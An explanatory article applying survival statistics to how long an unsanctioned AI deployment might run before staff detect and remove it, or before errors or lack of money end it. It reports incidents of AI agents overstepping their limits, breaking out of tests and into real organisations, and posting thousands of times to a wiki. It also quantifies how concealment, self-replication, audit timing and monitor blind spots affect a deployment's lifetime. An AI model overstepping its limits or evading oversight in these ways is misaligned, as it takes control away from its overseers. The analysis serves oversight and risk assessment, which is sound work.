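# How long an unsanctioned AI deployment could survive: hazard models of detection, error and repair

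## What does it mean to model the survival of a rogue deployment?

A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running autonomously without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, choosing each step itself and using tools such as a command line or a web browser. AI companies now run agents on their own computers for much of their engineering. The worry is that some of these agents might start copies of themselves that nobody has approved or is watching.

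Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. Medical researchers use it for the time from diagnosis to death, and engineers use it for the time until a part fails. Assuming a rogue deployment has already launched, researchers can use it to estimate how likely the deployment is to still be running a day, a month or a year later, and what most likely ended it if it isn't.

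### The term and its two settings

Buck Shlegeris introduced the concept of a rogue deployment in 2024, in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their developers. He meant any deployment of a model in which the developer's safety measures are absent, whether it was set up by the AI itself, an employee, or a thief running a stolen model in another datacenter. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, uses the term more narrowly, for agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR judges that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment but could not hide a sizeable one from an active investigation.

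METR's definition suits a survival model better, because the lifetime of a stolen model whose thieves direct its every move depends mostly on the thieves. The "or" in the definition also means that a deployment staff have discovered but not yet switched off is still rogue, because it lacks permission, so the time until it is switched off counts toward its lifetime.

Shlegeris also separated deployments inside the developer's datacenter from those outside it. An external deployment first requires getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the datacenter, and Shlegeris thought simple limits on uploads might do much to prevent this. An internal deployment is harder to prevent because it skips that step, but it is easier to end because the company knows where the machines are and can turn them all off as a last resort.

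Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026, on the model Claude Mythos Preview, treats rogue deployments inside and outside the company separately. An outside deployment would have to buy or steal computing power, while an inside one would use chips that many Anthropic employees have reason to monitor. The company's August 2026 risk report still lists the two as separate pathways, according to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*. They therefore need at least two survival curves, and an estimate for one is of little use in estimating the other.

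### Why duration matters

Shlegeris worries about rogue deployments because launching one might take very few actions, while causing a catastrophe would take a great many unless the AI were wildly more capable than humans. Causing one by amassing wealth, weapons or influence is hard for anyone. While safety measures are in place, each action towards a catastrophe is a chance to catch the AI. A rogue deployment removes many of those chances, provided it lasts long enough for the AI to finish what it needs to do.

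Some harms don't require a rogue deployment to survive for long. Anthropic singles out attacks that do their damage quickly, such as copying the weights out. The relevant number is the chance of surviving a few hours for harm of this kind, and the chance of surviving months for harm that accumulates. As a rough cutoff, Anthropic treats rogue deployments lasting less than a few days as transient, and assesses them together with targeted sabotage of safety research instead of with persistent deployments.

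A rogue deployment that survives only briefly may still do harm. Shlegeris points out that even ten GPUs (the chips that run AI models) for one hour would allow thousands of consecutive actions, which an AI could use to look for a way to set up something longer-lasting. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August risk report argues that when harm can be undone, a misbehaving model would probably try several times, monitors would probably catch at least one attempt, and staff could then repair the damage. That argument is much weaker when the first successful attempt does irreversible harm.

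### The clock and the event

In *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) insist on stating what the event is and when observation starts and finishes. For a rogue deployment, the natural start is when the first unapproved agent begins to run. Failed launches are excluded, because counting them as deployments of length zero would lower the whole survival curve and confuse how hard it is to start a deployment with how hard it is to keep one running.

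A rogue deployment most naturally ends when its last copy stops for good. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that would earn the money to keep themselves running, points out that once an agent can replicate, persistence is a property of the lineage rather than of any single instance. If one copy crashes and another keeps running, the deployment has not ended.

A survival model also needs a unit of time. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 safety evaluations of AI agents and found seventeen different units, ranging from a single tool call to a minute, so their rates can't be compared directly. Calendar days are the sensible choice here because investigations and bills run on the calendar, but the number of mistakes depends on how many actions the agent takes. An agent that works twice as fast, and just as carefully,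 has roughly twice the risk per day of making a mistake that ends its deployment.

### How a deployment can end

A rogue deployment may end because people find it and shut it down. It may make a fatal mistake, such as deleting something it needs to run. It may lose its money or computing power. *Self-Sovereign Agent* lists the costs that an independent agent's revenue would have to cover, including computing, storage and transaction fees, along with reserves for bad periods. The job or budget the deployment depends on may expire, or the agents may stop by themselves.

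Bouke's audit, which also covers 22 incidents in which agents overstepped or tried to overstep their limits, includes some examples of that last possibility. Google's Gemini broke off all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was a real system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed because of a misconfiguration, and tried to give up seven more times. None of these was a rogue deployment in METR's sense, and the agents reportedly carried on in thirteen of the 22 incidents, but the chance of a voluntary stop is evidently not zero.

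Bouke's own model follows an agent through successive attempts until the agent finishes its task, stops safely, or produces an effect outside its permitted scope. It does not cover what the agent does after that effect, which is roughly where this model starts.

If a mistake by the agent alerts staff, who then shut it down, the ending counts as detection. The error hazard covers only mistakes that end the deployment without anyone having found it. A clumsier agent can therefore raise both risks, and two investigators might well classify the same case differently. Clark and colleagues recommend choosing an end-point that cannot be misclassified, which is why cancer studies often count death from any cause. The equivalent here is that the deployment is no longer running, for whatever reason.

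Detection has stages, and a rogue deployment survives until it is removed. Someone can notice odd activity without understanding it, and understand it before getting rid of it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sanctioned test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert had already led staff to the agents' activity on June 27, but they decided they did not need to stop the run. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised only on July 20 that the Hugging Face breach was part of the same incident. Bouke builds this distinction into the mathematics by including monitors that can halt a run in the hazard and leaving out those that only record.

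### Survival, hazard and competing risks

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a deployment is still running at time t after it starts. It begins at 1 and never rises. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that the deployment ends now, given that it has lasted until now. If 100 deployments start, 50 are still running at the start of day 20 and one of them ends that day, the hazard for day 20 is one in 50, because only those 50 could have ended that day.

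Adding up the hazard from the start to time t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t), and the two are tied together by

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

A deployment has to survive each day in turn, so its daily chances of survival multiply. Multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logarithms, and for a small daily hazard h, the logarithm of (1 − h) is very nearly −h. The chance of surviving to day t, S(t), is therefore about exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the sum of the daily hazards. If the hazard is 0.05 a day for ten days and 0.01 a day for the next twenty, then H(30) = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and S(30) = exp(−0.7), or about 50%. H(t) is not a probability and can go above 1; Clark and colleagues describe it as the number of events expected per individual if the event could repeat. Survival is 37% when H(t) is 1 and 5% when it is 3.

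Where several causes could end a deployment and only the first to strike ever shows, statisticians speak of competing risks. Each cause has its own hazard, and the hazards add:

h(t) = h₁(t) + h₂(t) + …, so that S(t) = exp(−[H₁(t) + H₂(t) + …]).

A deployment that is never detected can still end through its own mistakes. Suppose that over one month detection contributes 0.5 to the cumulative hazard and fatal mistakes contribute 1.2. The probability of survival is then exp(−1.7), or about 18%. Perfect concealment would remove the 0.5 and raise that probability only to exp(−1.2), or about 30%. Even that increase depends on hiding not raising the error rate, which is doubtful because hiding is extra work that creates more chances for error.

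The probability that one particular cause has ended the deployment by time t is the cumulative incidence of that cause:

F₁(t) = ∫ h₁(u) S(u) du, taken from u = 0 to t.

The incidence of one cause is the chance S(u) that the deployment has survived to each moment u, multiplied by the hazard from that cause at that moment and added up over time. Because S(u) depends on every hazard, estimating the incidence of one cause requires estimating the rest. *Predictors of competing mortality to invasive breast cancer incidence* makes the same point about screening, noting that a woman's risk of developing breast cancer by a given age depends partly on her risk of dying of something else first. In one of Bouke's worked cases, two endings each have a 10% chance at every attempt. After ten attempts, each accounts for about 45% of the runs, compared with 65% if it were the only possible ending.

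### Ten invented deployments

Suppose an all-seeing observer follows ten deployments for 30 days. (Only an invented example allows this. In real life nobody would know that deployments 9 and 10 existed.)

| Deployment | Last day on record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fatal mistake |
| 2 | 2 | Staff found and removed it |
| 3 | 4 | Staff found and removed it |
| 4 | 6 | Fatal mistake |
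| 5 | 10 | Still running when the observer lost track of it |
| 6 | 12 | Staff found and removed it |
| 7 | 17 | Money ran out |
| 8 | 24 | Staff found and removed it |
| 9 | 30 | Still running |
| 10 | 30 | Still running |

The records of deployments 5, 9 and 10 are censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event, so each gives only a lower bound on the lifetime. Leaving them out would make the average lifetime look too short, because the seven completed lifetimes average 9.4 days, while these three deployments lasted at least 10, 30 and 30 days.

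The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which takes the share of deployments under observation that survived each day on which one ended, and multiplies these shares. All ten deployments are running at the start, and the first four endings reduce survival to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Deployment 5 is then lost to observation, which leaves five under observation on day 12. One of those ends, so survival becomes 0.6 × 4/5 = 0.48. The endings on days 17 and 24 reduce it to 0.36 and 0.24. The estimate of S(30) is 24%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.43, and the median lifetime is 12 days.

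This works only if the observer's losing track of a deployment is unrelated to how long it will survive. If the observer lost deployment 5 because its agents had become unusually good at hiding, the survival estimate would be too low.

Researchers already apply survival analysis to ordinary AI agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) measured how long agents held off from claiming a reward, over up to 20 steps. It plotted the results as Kaplan–Meier curves and recorded agents that never claimed the reward as censored at step 20.

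Bouke also treats an expired budget as censoring, provided the limit was fixed in advance and did not depend on how the run was going. Whether this is right for a rogue deployment depends on the question. Expiry counts as an ending if we are asking how long the deployment ran, but it only cuts the observation short if we are asking how long the deployment could have escaped discovery. In 79 of the 102 evaluations Bouke audited, the published results group exhausted budgets with failures, so they don't give a clear answer to either question.

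The cumulative incidence of detection is 44% by day 30. Detections on days 2 and 4 contribute 10 percentage points each. Those on days 12 and 24 contribute 12 points each, because the deployments still under observation by then also represent the one the observer lost track of. Fatal mistakes account for 20% and lack of money for 12%, and the remaining 24% are still running.

Running Kaplan–Meier on detection alone, with every other ending treated as censored, overstates the probability of detection, giving 59% instead of 44%. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that such a number has been interpreted as the probability in an ideal world where the other endings do not exist. In the actual world, a deployment that has already destroyed itself can no longer be detected. Doing the same for mistakes and for money gives 23% and 25%, and the three estimates add up to 106%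 of the deployments, even though two of the ten are still running.

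## How long would a deployment last if its risk never changed?

The simplest survival model keeps the hazard at the same value every day. Call the detection hazard d and the error hazard e, and leave out money, expired budgets and voluntary stops, which would only add more terms. The cumulative hazard after t days is then (d + e)t, so

S(t) = exp(−(d + e)t).

If the risk never changes, survival falls along the same exponential curve as radioactive decay. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, gives the median lifetime as 0.693 divided by the rate and the mean as 1 divided by the rate. Suppose the two hazards total 1% a day. Half of all deployments would end by day 69, but the mean lifetime would be 100 days because a few would last a very long time. About 74% would survive the first 30 days and 2.6% would survive a year. Nobody has measured either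 hazard for rogue deployments, so the 1% is only illustrative.

### Why the larger hazard sets the limit

If detection and fatal mistakes each contribute a hazard of 1% a day, the total hazard is 2% a day and the median survival time is 35 days. Eliminating fatal mistakes would only double the median, to 69 days, because the 1% detection hazard would remain.

| Detection, per day | Fatal mistakes, per day | Median lifetime | Survive a year | Endings due to detection |
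|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 35 days | 0.07% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 63 days | 1.8% | 91% |
| 1% | 0 | 69 days | 2.6% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63 days | 1.8% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 347 days | 48% | 50% |

With detection at 1% a day, a tenfold cut in fatal mistakes adds 28 days to the median, and eliminating the rest adds only six more. The total hazard can't fall below the detection rate d, so the median can't exceed 0.693/d however careful the agent is. Similarly, if fatal mistakes occur at rate e, the median can't exceed 0.693/e however well the deployment is hidden.

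Removing the errors has a much bigger effect on one-year survival, raising it from 0.07% to 2.6%, a factor of 38. This is because removing a hazard e multiplies the chance of surviving to day t by exp(et), which grows with time. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay that applies a constant hazard to AI agents' success on tasks, that dividing the hazard by k at all times stretches the whole survival curve in time by a factor of k. Halving both hazards therefore doubles both the median survival time and the time by which 90% of deployments have ended.

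The share of endings due to detection is d/(d + e). Random's *The Exponential Distribution*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, proves that when independent causes have constant rates, the chance that a given cause occurs first is proportional to its rate. This share is the same for early and late endings. If fatal mistakes caused most endings in the first week and detection caused most of the later ones, no single pair of constant hazards could fit the whole group.

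Removing errors also makes detection slightly more common, because staff find some of the deployments that errors would have ended. With both hazards at 1% a day, staff find 23% of deployments within 30 days, compared with 26% when there are no errors.

These calculations treat the causes as independent. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* lists independence as an assumption of the standard competing-risk model. The assumption is doubtful for AI agents because some mistakes alert staff. Suppose half of the 1% detection hazard comes from such mistakes. An agent that made no mistakes of any kind would then have a hazard of 0.5% a day instead of 2%, and its median lifetime would quadruple to 139 days.

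### A process without memory

Under a known constant hazard, a deployment that has survived 100 days has exactly the same prospects as one that started this morning. If the total hazard is h, the chance of lasting another t days after already lasting s days is

S(s + t) / S(s) = exp(−h(s + t)) / exp(−hs) = exp(−ht),

and s has dropped out. At 1% a day, the chance of surviving one more year is 2.6% on the first day and still 2.6% on day 1,000. This is why the half-life is the same from any starting point. Random also proves the converse, that a continuous lifetime with this memoryless property must have a constant hazard.

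So a deployment that has escaped discovery for six months is as likely to be discovered the next day as one that has just started. Its age greatly affects how much harm it may already have done, but not how much longer it would have run.

### Counting actions instead of days

Much of the risk may come from what the agents do, however long they take over it. If each risky action has a probability p of ending the deployment, and the actions are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is

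(1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is one in 1,000, half of all deployments have ended after 693 risky actions. At ten such actions a day, that takes about 69 days, the same median as in the 1%-a-day model. The two versions agree closely whenever each action carries little risk and the pace is steady.

A clock that counts actions and one that counts time give different results when the pace of work varies. If all the risk comes from actions, a project that needs 500 of them has a 61% chance of being finished, whether it takes a week or a year. If all the risk comes from the passing of time, finishing sooner improves the chance. Shlegeris's argument that a catastrophe would take a great many actions fits the action clock better, because it depends on whether the deployment survives enough actions.

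Survival is better measured in actions when a monitor checks each action, or when each could break something the deployment needs. Days are better for risks that continue while the agents sit idle. Engineers face the same choice with aircraft. Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, list age, flight hours and number of landings as measures of use that all matter.

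One way to choose a clock, such as days or actions, is to find the one on which lifetimes vary least relative to their average. *Choice of the best time scale for system reliability analysis* (1993) reports that combining several clocks can reduce this relative variation considerably. Under a constant hazard, the standard deviation of lifetimes equals their mean, so lifetimes vary widely even on the right clock. If the risk comes from actions and deployments work at different speeds, lifetimes counted in days will vary even more.

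A model can also combine risk from elapsed time with risk from each action. *A Failure Model for Equipments Undergoing Complex Operation* adds a rate for operating time to a rate for each cycle of use. For a deployment, the equivalent chance of surviving t days and n risky actions is S = exp(−(at + bn)), where a is the hazard per day and b is the hazard per risky action. If a is 0.2% and b is 0.1%, a deployment that takes 100 risky actions over 30 days has an 85% chance of surviving. Spreading the same actions over 300 days lowers that chance to 50%.

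A failure rate from one test isn't enough to estimate p because, as Bouke warns, a rate measured at a single step limit can't be read as a hazard per attempt. Suppose that 10% of test runs end in a fatal mistake within 100 actions. This result is consistent with every action being equally risky, in which case p is about 0.1% and the chance of surviving 10,000 actions is about 0.003%. It is also consistent with all the danger lying in the first few actions, in which case that chance is still 90%.

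### When the rate is unknown

Suppose half of all rogue deployments face a total hazard of 0.1% a day and the other half face 5%. About 35% of all the deployments would survive a year, because 69% of the low-risk half would last that long and almost none of the high-risk half would. Applying the average hazard of 2.55% a day to every deployment would wrongly give a one-year survival of about 0.01%.

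Using the average hazard gives a close estimate for the first week, 84% survival compared with a true figure of 85%. Over a year the estimate is far too low, because nearly all of the average hazard comes from the high-risk half, while nearly all of the survivors are in the low-risk half.

| Day | Still running | Survivors that are low-risk | Hazard among survivors, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 2.55% |
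| 30 | 60% | 81% | 1.0% |
| 60 | 50% | 95% | 0.35% |
| 90 | 46% | 99% | 0.16% |
| 365 | 35% | almost 100% | 0.10% |

The hazard in the last column falls by a factor of 25 because the riskiest deployments have dropped out, even though no individual deployment has become safer. Statisticians call unobserved differences in risk between deployments "frailty".

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, work through a similar case in which 80% of a group has a hazard of 0.06 and the rest 0.01. The hazard for the whole group starts at 0.05 and drops to about 0.014 by time 75, though neither subgroup's hazard changes. They apply this to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls the longer they have been out. That decline could appear because each of them is gradually reforming, or because some had reformed from the start and the others soon reoffended. Likewise, a deployment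 that has been running for a year may have been in an unusually safe position all along, so its age alone doesn't show that the agents have learned to hide.

The averages can also mislead a company deciding what to fix. In the two-rate example, doubling the 5% hazard to 10% nearly doubles the average hazard but leaves one-year survival at 35%. Survival falls to 24% if the 0.1% hazard doubles to 0.2% instead, even though the average hazard barely changes.

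Frailty also weakens the test based on causes of ending. If the high-risk deployments are mostly those prone to fatal mistakes, such mistakes will cause most of the early endings and detection will cause most of the later ones, even though every deployment has constant hazards. Vaupel and Yashin similarly point out that, in a mixed population, reducing one cause of death can change the observed rate of another, even when the two are independent in each person.

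The 50–50 split could instead describe uncertainty about one rate that all deployments share. Any single deployment would still have a 35% chance of surviving one year, but the chances for a group would change. If ten deployments each draw their rate separately, the chance that at least one survives the year is about 99%. If all ten share the same unknown rate, the chance is about 50%, because half the time they all face a 5% daily risk of ending and almost certainly none survives the year.

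When the hazard is constant, a deployment's age helps predict its remaining lifetime only if the observer doesn't know the rate. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) considers a constant hazard that is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. The longer the deployment survives, the less likely the high values become, and after t days the estimated hazard approaches 1/t. That is roughly 1% a day after 100 days and 0.5% after 200, and the median remaining lifetime is about equal to the age so far. The estimate falls because survival is evidence that the deployment was already robust, not because survival makes it more robust. The estimate can fall even while the true hazard rises, provided the hazard rises no faster than a power of time.

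Ord's result holds only if the hazard could be very close to zero. If every deployment is certain to face a risk of at least 0.1% a day, the estimate eventually stops falling, as it does in the table. The chance of long survival therefore depends heavily on whether some deployments face almost no risk, and an average over known cases would be little help in finding that out.

A single survival curve can't distinguish real improvement from frailty. Ord suggests inspecting individual cases closely or repeating the experiment on the same case. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) studies the same problem in AI agents' work and concludes that repeated runs can identify how the hazard changes within a task, but success rates across tasks of different lengths can't. Researchers could repeat a simulated deployment many times, but they can't repeat a real one.

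### What a constant hazard assumes

A single deployment has a constant hazard only if staff don't get better at looking for it and the agents don't get better or worse at their work. Traces also can't pile up, the deployment can't grow in a way that changes its risk, and no budget can run out on a fixed date. These conditions may be close enough to true over a few days, but it would be surprising if they held for a year.

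There is still a respectable argument for assuming constant risk. In *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, Collins and Huzurbazar review a 1960 theorem about machines with many parts, where the failure of any part stops the machine and engineers replace that part at once. Even if each part ages, the whole machine fails at a nearly constant rate, provided that the parts fail independently, no part causes a large share of the failures, and the machine has settled into a steady state. Ten parts were enough in one of their simulations. They note that a similar result holds for the time to first failure, under somewhat different conditions. That result is the better comparison here because a deployment ends only once.

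If hundreds of people and programs each had a small, independent chance of finding a rogue deployment, a constant detection hazard would be a fair approximation. It would be a poor one if a single security team made most of the detections, or if one company-wide audit could expose everything. It would also be poor for a deployment that had just launched, which would not yet be in a steady state.

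Assuming a constant failure rate has misled engineers before. In *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, Peter, Das and Pecht describe how a US military handbook assigned constant failure rates to electronic parts, partly because this made the calculations easy. Tests around 1960 suggested that failure rates fell with time, but defenders of the method dismissed the results as anomalies. When a formula for 4K memory chips was extended to 64K chips, it predicted a failure every 13 seconds. The handbook's methods were still in use in 2013.

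A constant hazard is still a sensible place to start, because it needs only one number and makes departures from it easy to spot. Ord used it as a default for AI agents' tasks for similar reasons, then gave it up in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* when better analysis went against it. NIST notes that a series of constant weekly or monthly rates can also approximate any changing hazard. For example, if a deployment faced a hazard of 3% a day for its first 30 days and 0.5% a day after that, its cumulative hazard over a year would be 0.9 + 1.675 = 2.575, and its chance of surviving the year would be about 8%.

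## Does the risk of detection rise or fall as a deployment goes on?

The detection hazard stays constant only if people look equally hard every day for something that stays equally easy to see. A monitoring program that checks every agent's actions in the same way each day comes close to this, as long as the deployment doesn't change. For other routes to detection, the hazard changes over time.

| Route to detection | Effect on the hazard over time |
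|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | Constant |
| Periodic audits | Zero between audits, with a jump at each one |
| Accumulating traces | Rises |
| Growing use of computing power | Rises, very fast if growth is exponential |
| Defenders learning from other cases | Rises for all deployments at once, whatever their age |
| Familiarity or neglect | Falls |
| Early removal of the easiest cases | Appears to fall across a group, though no single deployment gets safer |

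### Audits

Suppose a company reviews all its running agents once a month, and each review has a chance q of finding the deployment. If the reviews are independent, the chance of surviving m of them is

(1 − q)ᵐ.

The probability of survival drops at each audit and stays level in between. If each audit has a 30% chance (q) of catching a deployment, 70% of deployments survive one audit, 34% survive three and 1.4% survive twelve. Each audit adds −ln(0.7), or 0.36, to the cumulative hazard, which is as much as a constant hazard of 1.2% a day adds in a month. A constant hazard therefore approximates monthly audits well over a year but poorly over a week, which may or may not include an audit.

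If a deployment starts at a random time between audits that are Δ days apart, and each audit has a probability q of detecting it, its average lifetime is Δ(1/q − 1/2) days. On average, it runs for half an interval before the first audit and then survives (1 − q)/q audits, each of which adds a full interval. With monthly audits and q at 30%, the average lifetime is 85 days. Auditing twice as often cuts it to 43 days, and doubling q instead cuts it to 35.

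Checking more often helps less when there is nothing to detect yet. Lv, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases*, use the same kind of product to model mass testing in the Chinese city of Xi'an, which had a Covid outbreak in 2021. The chance that a test detects an infection is zero after one day, 33% after four and 80% after eight, then falls to 34% by day 21. In their model, testing everyone twice a day instead of weekly means 14 times as many tests, but it shortens the average time to find an outbreak by only about 60%, from 7.5 days to 2.9.

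The formula also assumes that auditors who miss a deployment once are no more likely to miss it again, but Anthropic's tests suggest that they are. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the company tried its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. They must have caught each of the other 12 at least once, so they caught at least 23% of the attacks in an average trial. If the trials had been independent, at most about three attacks would have escaped detection in all ten, rather than 20.

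Repeating the same check evidently raises the chance of detection much less than (1 − q)ᵐ implies, and using a different auditor may raise it more. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate several incidents in its cybersecurity tests, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Traces and growth

An agent's actions on a company's machines usually leave records. If these pile up steadily, and the chance that someone comes across one is proportional to how many there are, the hazard rises in a straight line from zero. Suppose it gains 0.02 percentage points a day, reaching 1% a day on day 50. Then H(t) = 0.0001t², and the median lifetime is 83 days. About 91% of deployments survive the first 30 days, but only about two in a million survive a year. A constant hazard of 1% a day has a fairly similar median, 69 days, yet leaves 2.6% running after a year. (This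 is a Weibull model with shape k = 2. A shape above 1 means that the hazard rises with time, and one below 1 means that it falls.)

Traces add to the hazard only if companies keep them and somebody reads them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports that no agent in its collection took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could catch every case "if applied". If a company keeps its logs for only 90 days, traces stop accumulating after that and the hazard levels off.

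Growth can raise the hazard much faster. Take ten copies, each with a detection hazard of 0.02% a day, and suppose that finding one leads staff to all of them. At a fixed size the total hazard is 0.2% a day and the median lifetime is 347 days. If the number of copies doubles every 14 days, there are 10e^(rt) of them at time t, where r = ln 2/14, or about 0.0495 a day. The hazard is then

h(t) = 0.0002 × 10e^(rt) = 0.002e^(rt),

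and adding it up from the start gives

H(t) = (0.002/r)(e^(rt) − 1).

The median is the time at which H(t) reaches ln 2, or 0.693. That requires e^(rt) = 1 + 0.693r/0.002, which is about 18.2, so t is about 59 days. By then there are 182 copies.

Making each copy harder to find extends a deployment that keeps doubling much less than one of fixed size. Cutting the hazard per copy to a tenth would raise the median time to detection from 347 days to 3,466 at fixed size, but only from 59 days to 104 with doubling, because about 46 more days of growth multiply the number of copies by ten and cancel the reduction.

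The growing deployment is typically detected sooner, but it gets about as much done first. Each copy-day (one copy running for one day) carries the same risk, so in both cases the median deployment is detected after about 3,470 copy-days. With growth, the deployment reaches that total in 59 days instead of 347. If the harm depends on how much the agents do, as Shlegeris's argument about the number of actions suggests, the growing deployment would do about as much harm.

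In *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, Trapman and Bootsma (2008) model an outbreak in which each infected person has the same constant chance of detection. They prove that the number of people infected at first detection follows a geometric distribution, which has only one parameter. Data on that number alone therefore can't separate the rate of spread from the rate of detection. Similarly, investigators who knew only how many copies each deployment had when it was discovered couldn't tell whether it had grown quickly under close monitoring or slowly under light monitoring.

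A deployment will be larger when it is first detected if new copies take time to become detectable. *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2019) shows that a lag of λ days multiplies the size at first detection by e^(rλ), where r is the daily growth rate. For copies that double every 14 days, a two-week lag means twice as many copies. Faster detection isn't always worth the money, though. For a slow-spreading plant disease in the UK, the paper found that a test able to detect infection 11 days sooner would cost 1.9 times as much as visual inspection for the same protection. The test would pay for itself only if the disease grew by more than about 6% a day, and the copies here grow by about 5%.

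Growth also makes an audit more likely to find rogue agents. *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* models repeated sampling with a chance of detection that rises with the variant's share of infections. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents, ten of them rogue, and inspectors examine 100 at random each week and recognise any rogue agent they see. The chance of detection passes 50% at the 70th weekly inspection if the number of rogue agents stays at ten, and at the ninth if it doubles every two weeks.

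It is uncertain whether the hazard grows in proportion to the number of copies. If each copy has a 5% chance of discovery in a month, ten independent copies give a 40% chance that staff find at least one. But copies of one model in one place probably aren't independent. Bouke derives bounds for the similar case of several agents that might overstep their limits. Applied to these ten copies, those bounds would give a chance anywhere between 5% and 50%.

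The hazard could also rise faster than the number of copies if total use becomes too heavy for people to ignore. In July 2026, heavy activity by OpenAI's agents knocked out an internal package server, and staff opened a security incident the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### When one discovery leads to others

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the earliest incidents dated from April and that two of the organisations had not noticed them. The search eventually covered about 481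 million transcripts, and one case from January was not discovered until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Those runs were approved tests that went wrong, so the search didn't end a rogue deployment. It would probably have raised the hazard for any live rogue deployment that left similar records, though the January case suggests that even a large review can miss things. An audit's q has to account for both the chance that the audit covers the right records and the chance that reviewers recognise what they see.

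When security staff learn from a case at another company, the risk of detection rises from the date of that disclosure, whatever the deployment's age. Suppose a deployment faces a detection hazard of 0.2% a day until another company discloses a similar case, and 2% a day afterwards. Without any disclosure, 48% of deployments would survive a year. If a disclosure has a 1% chance of coming each day, only about 3% would. Because the news would reach all security staff at once, many deployments could end within a short period.

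How quickly this works depends on how quickly companies publish. In one of the incidents Bouke audited, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on June 18, 2026. OpenAI detected this on August 11 and disclosed it on September 24, so other companies could not learn from the incident until 98 days after it happened. The lessons may also not carry over to new kinds of behaviour. OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching the types of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face incident, but that may not help much with different ones.

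### Familiarity and neglect

Attention can also fade as staff get used to a process that has been there for months, or take an alert less seriously because similar ones came to nothing. Suppose this halves the detection hazard every 30 days from a starting value of 1% a day. The cumulative hazard then never exceeds 0.01 × 30/ln 2, or 0.43, so staff would never find 65% of the deployments. If the hazard instead stops falling at 0.1% a day, staff would eventually find every deployment that kept running, with a median of about 400 days. The long-run result therefore depends mostly on whether a small risk of detection always remains.

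There is little evidence that attention fades as a deployment goes on. The best-known case of neglect is DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents. Few people were probably watching the wiki, which would make the hazard of detection low from the first day but doesn't suggest that it fell. The hazard may even have risen as posts accumulated, because 17,000 posts are easier to notice than ten.

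The trials of Anthropic's monitors show how frailty can make a hazard appear to fall even when the monitors work as well in the last trial as in the first. The first trial would remove all eight attacks that the monitors always catch, while the 20 they never catch would remain after the tenth.

### From the first sign to removal

Staff have to notice a deployment, understand it and then remove it, one stage after another, so the time to removal is the sum of the three:

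T = T(notice) + T(understand) + T(remove).

Because the stages happen in turn, the average total duration is the sum of their average durations, even if the stages depend on one another. For competing causes, the total hazard is the sum of the individual hazards, because all the causes threaten the deployment at the same time.

Suppose it takes staff 60 days on average to notice a deployment, 20 to understand it and two to remove it. Halving the time to notice saves 30 days, while instant removal saves two. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents using an unauthorised message board and the internet, but the leaders handling a security incident in early July didn't know about the message board. The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That should shorten the time from an alert to a stop,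 but it doesn't shorten the time before the alert.

Even if every stage has a constant rate, the hazard of removal rises. With two stages that each end at 1% a day, the chance that the deployment is still running after t days is

S(t) = (1 + 0.01t)e^(−0.01t).

The hazard of removal starts at zero, because nobody has noticed anything yet. It reaches 0.5% a day by day 100 and slowly approaches 1%. The median survival time is 168 days, compared with 69 for a single stage at the same rate. When one stage is much slower than the rest, this early rise ends quickly, and the slow stage almost entirely determines how long the deployment survives.

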